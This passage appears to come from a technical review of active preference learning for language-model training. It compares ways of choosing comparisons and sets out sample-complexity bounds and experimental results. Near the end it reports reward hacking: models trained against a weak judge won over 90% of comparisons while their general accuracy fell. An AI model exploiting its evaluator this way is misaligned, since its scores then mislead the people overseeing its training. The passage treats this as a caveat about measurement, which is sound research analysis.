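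The repeat experiments used several automated judges, from a small text classifier to models in the GPT-5 family. With Qwen3-1.7B and a strong reward model as judge, the two-step rule and random choice each won 50% to 60% of comparisons against the starting model, with no significant difference. With GPT-5-mini as judge, the two-step rule did worse than random choice. Random choice was also competitive in the experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model and the better GPT-5 judges. Each cycle of choosing and training took about 20 times as long with the rule as with random choice.

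Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own responses already provide useful and varied comparisons, so selecting among them adds little. They acknowledge that larger models might behave differently and that they tested only one selection rule.

The rule did help one model that was prone to collapse, Gemma-2B. When it learned to be harmless from random pairs, its average accuracy on general tests fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With chosen pairs, its accuracy changed by less than half a point. The results for random pairs varied widely, with standard deviations of 14 to 16 points, because only some runs collapsed. Choosing the pairs seems to have prevented these collapses, but it didn't raise the win rate.

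A similar rule did better in *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested selection on reasoning problems. One of the base models solved 23.5% of a set of school mathematics problems before training. After four rounds, it solved 34.6% with random pairs, 36.6% with pairs chosen for high entropy, 37.3% with pairs whose winner the model was most certain about, and 39.4% with the two criteria combined. But on harder competition problems, none of the three rules beat random choice in the first round. The paper's own method reached 43.6% on the school problems, but it also trained on pairs that the model had labelled itself, so its lead doesn't come from choosing questions alone.

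### Bounds on the number of comparisons

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2025) prove a limit on how many comparisons an algorithm needs if it requests them only when uncertainty is high. Their algorithm, APPO, assumes that a response's reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features. For each new pair of responses, it calculates how well earlier comparisons covered the difference between the two responses' features. It requests a comparison from the evaluator only if the remaining uncertainty is above a threshold Γ.

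Let Δ be the smallest gap in reward between a best response and one that is not equally good. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, APPO asks at most

*d*² / Δ²

questions, however many prompts it deals with. The reason is that every question reduces the uncertainty about similar pairs. The squared uncertainties of all the questions asked can add up to only about *d*. Each question contributes at least Γ², so there can be at most about *d*/Γ² of them. Setting Γ to Δ/√*d*, small enough to tell the best response from the next, gives the formula. The total reward lost by choosing worse responses is at most about *d*²/Δ, which also stays fixed as the number of prompts grows.

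When rewards go up to 1, the formula gives 10,000 questions for ten features and a gap of 0.1, and 400 million for 1,000 features and a gap of 0.05. Language models represent text with many features, so the bound doesn't explain the savings in practice. Setting the program's threshold also requires knowing Δ, and Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values.

Their practical version, ADPO, uses DPO, so the proof doesn't apply to it. It asks about a pair only if the model's scores for the two responses are close. Otherwise it trains on the model's own prediction, called a *pseudo-label*. This is how it performed on three standard tests, using datasets that already had labels:

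| Training method | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on every pair | 62,000 | 62.8 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 34,000 | 62.9 |
| ADPO | 16,000 | 65.9 |

Without pseudo-labels, choosing which pairs to label gave the same score with half as many labels. But ordinary DPO had almost stopped improving after 15,000 to 30,000 labels, depending on the test, so a random half of the data might have done nearly as well. Most of ADPO's advantage came from the pseudo-labels, even though only about 76% of them agreed with the real labels. When GPT-4 judged the models' writing instead, ADPO scored slightly lower than DPO.

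ADPO also uses only one model's scores, so close scores could mean either that the plausible reward functions disagree or that they all rate the responses about equally.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, use the size of the gap and the uncertainty about it together. Their program has a fixed set of pairs and has to learn which response is better in every one. Standard methods ask about the pair with the most uncertain gap. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm asks about the pair with the highest value of

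(margin of uncertainty) − |estimated gap|

Suppose the program estimates one gap as 3 ± 2 and another as 0.2 ± 0.5. The first is more uncertain, but every value in its range favours the same response, so its score is −1. The plausible reward functions disagree about which response is better in the second, so its score is higher, at 0.3, and the program asks about that one.

This can save many questions. Suppose there are *d* pairs with unrelated gaps, one equal to a small ε and the rest equal to 1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a method that always asks about the most uncertain gap needs *d*/ε² answers, because it asks about every pair as often as the hardest one. Zhao and Jun prove that their rule needs only *d* + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 200 answers instead of 10,000.

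For their more elaborate algorithm, Zhao and Jun prove a bound that depends on the particular set of pairs. Let λ be a way of sharing out the questions among the pairs, *g*(*z*) the true gap for pair *z*, and V_λ(*z*) the variance of the estimated gap, multiplied by the number of questions. The difficulty of the problem is

ρ\* = min_λ max_*z* V_λ(*z*) / *g*(*z*)²

The main part of the bound is proportional to ρ\*, apart from logarithmic factors. A proven lower bound also applies to any method that is reliable on all such problems. ρ\* is at most about 2.8 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound if no true gap is larger than 3, but it may be 51 times that quantity if gaps can be as large as 6.

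The rest of the bound is far from practical. For 15 features and 100 pairs, the formula for the algorithm's opening stage alone requires millions of labels. In a test of that size, Zhao and Jun used 75 labels for this stage. They generated 60 pairs with large gaps and 40 with small ones, then counted how many winners each method could identify with confidence. Their method did best with 10,048 labels and with 20,000. A method that always chose the pair with the smallest estimated gap did worst, because the small-gap pairs all depended on much the same features, so labels for them gave little information about the other pairs.

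Zhao and Jun also tested the simpler rule on the Anthropic HH dataset of existing preference labels for helpful and harmless responses. In 50 runs, reward models trained on the comparisons it chose predicted the preferred response more accurately than those trained on comparisons chosen at random or by four other methods. Zhao and Jun then used the reward models to pick the best of eight new responses to each prompt. Two larger reward models generally gave higher scores to the responses picked using the simpler rule's reward models than to those picked using the other methods' models, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

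### Why the results differ

The studies measure the benefit of choosing comparisons against different baselines. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against a model that learned only from comparisons of its initial responses. In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, the model always learned from its latest responses, so even randomly chosen comparisons had the benefit of online training. The tenfold saving is therefore compatible with a much smaller one in Oh and colleagues' experiments.

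Asghari and colleagues ask about the pairs with the most disagreement, but train the language model mainly on other pairs. For every 64 answers, their online method uses the reward model to make 512 comparisons between responses, most of them between a high-scoring response and a low-scoring one. This lets them ask informative questions and still train on clear examples. With DPO, the same pairs have to serve as both questions and training examples, which probably explains why InfoMax did so badly at fine-tuning. Asghari and colleagues also found that versions of their method without a reward model were not competitive with the full version.

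Large gaps helped Melikidze and colleagues much more than Oh and colleagues, probably because their responses came from thirty models of very different sizes, which produced some excellent responses and some terrible ones. Oh and colleagues used a single model, whose responses were likely closer in quality, so even the widest gap among them may have been small. Neither study shows that questions with an even split are bad for learning what an evaluator wants, since the large-gap methods have a different purpose.

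The simulated evaluator used by Asghari and colleagues probably makes choosing comparisons look more useful than it would be with people. It answers with exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities that the reward model assumes, and its mistakes are independent, whereas people also make persistent errors. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, training on human answers often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer simulated answers.

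Win rates can also be misleading. Asghari and colleagues used the same simulated evaluator for training and testing, so a model that learned to exploit the evaluator's quirks would appear to improve. Oh and colleagues saw this happen with their weakest judge, where some models won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on general tests fell by more than ten points. A much larger evaluator should be harder to exploit, but a win rate alone can't show whether a model has exploited it.

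The three 2026 studies with the main results all used models as evaluators. Results from tests on people's existing answers are less consistent. BAL-PM needed at least a third fewer labels, while *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* found no advantage over random choice on crowd-sourced comparisons. In such tests, the program can choose only among pairs that people have already compared, so the results don't show how people would handle the questions it would ask if it could choose freely.

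Live evaluators would also add waiting time. Asghari and colleagues' program updates the model after every 64 answers, so 20,000 answers take more than 300 rounds. Ji and colleagues point out that when people do the labelling, asking them during training may be slower than collecting a large dataset all at once.
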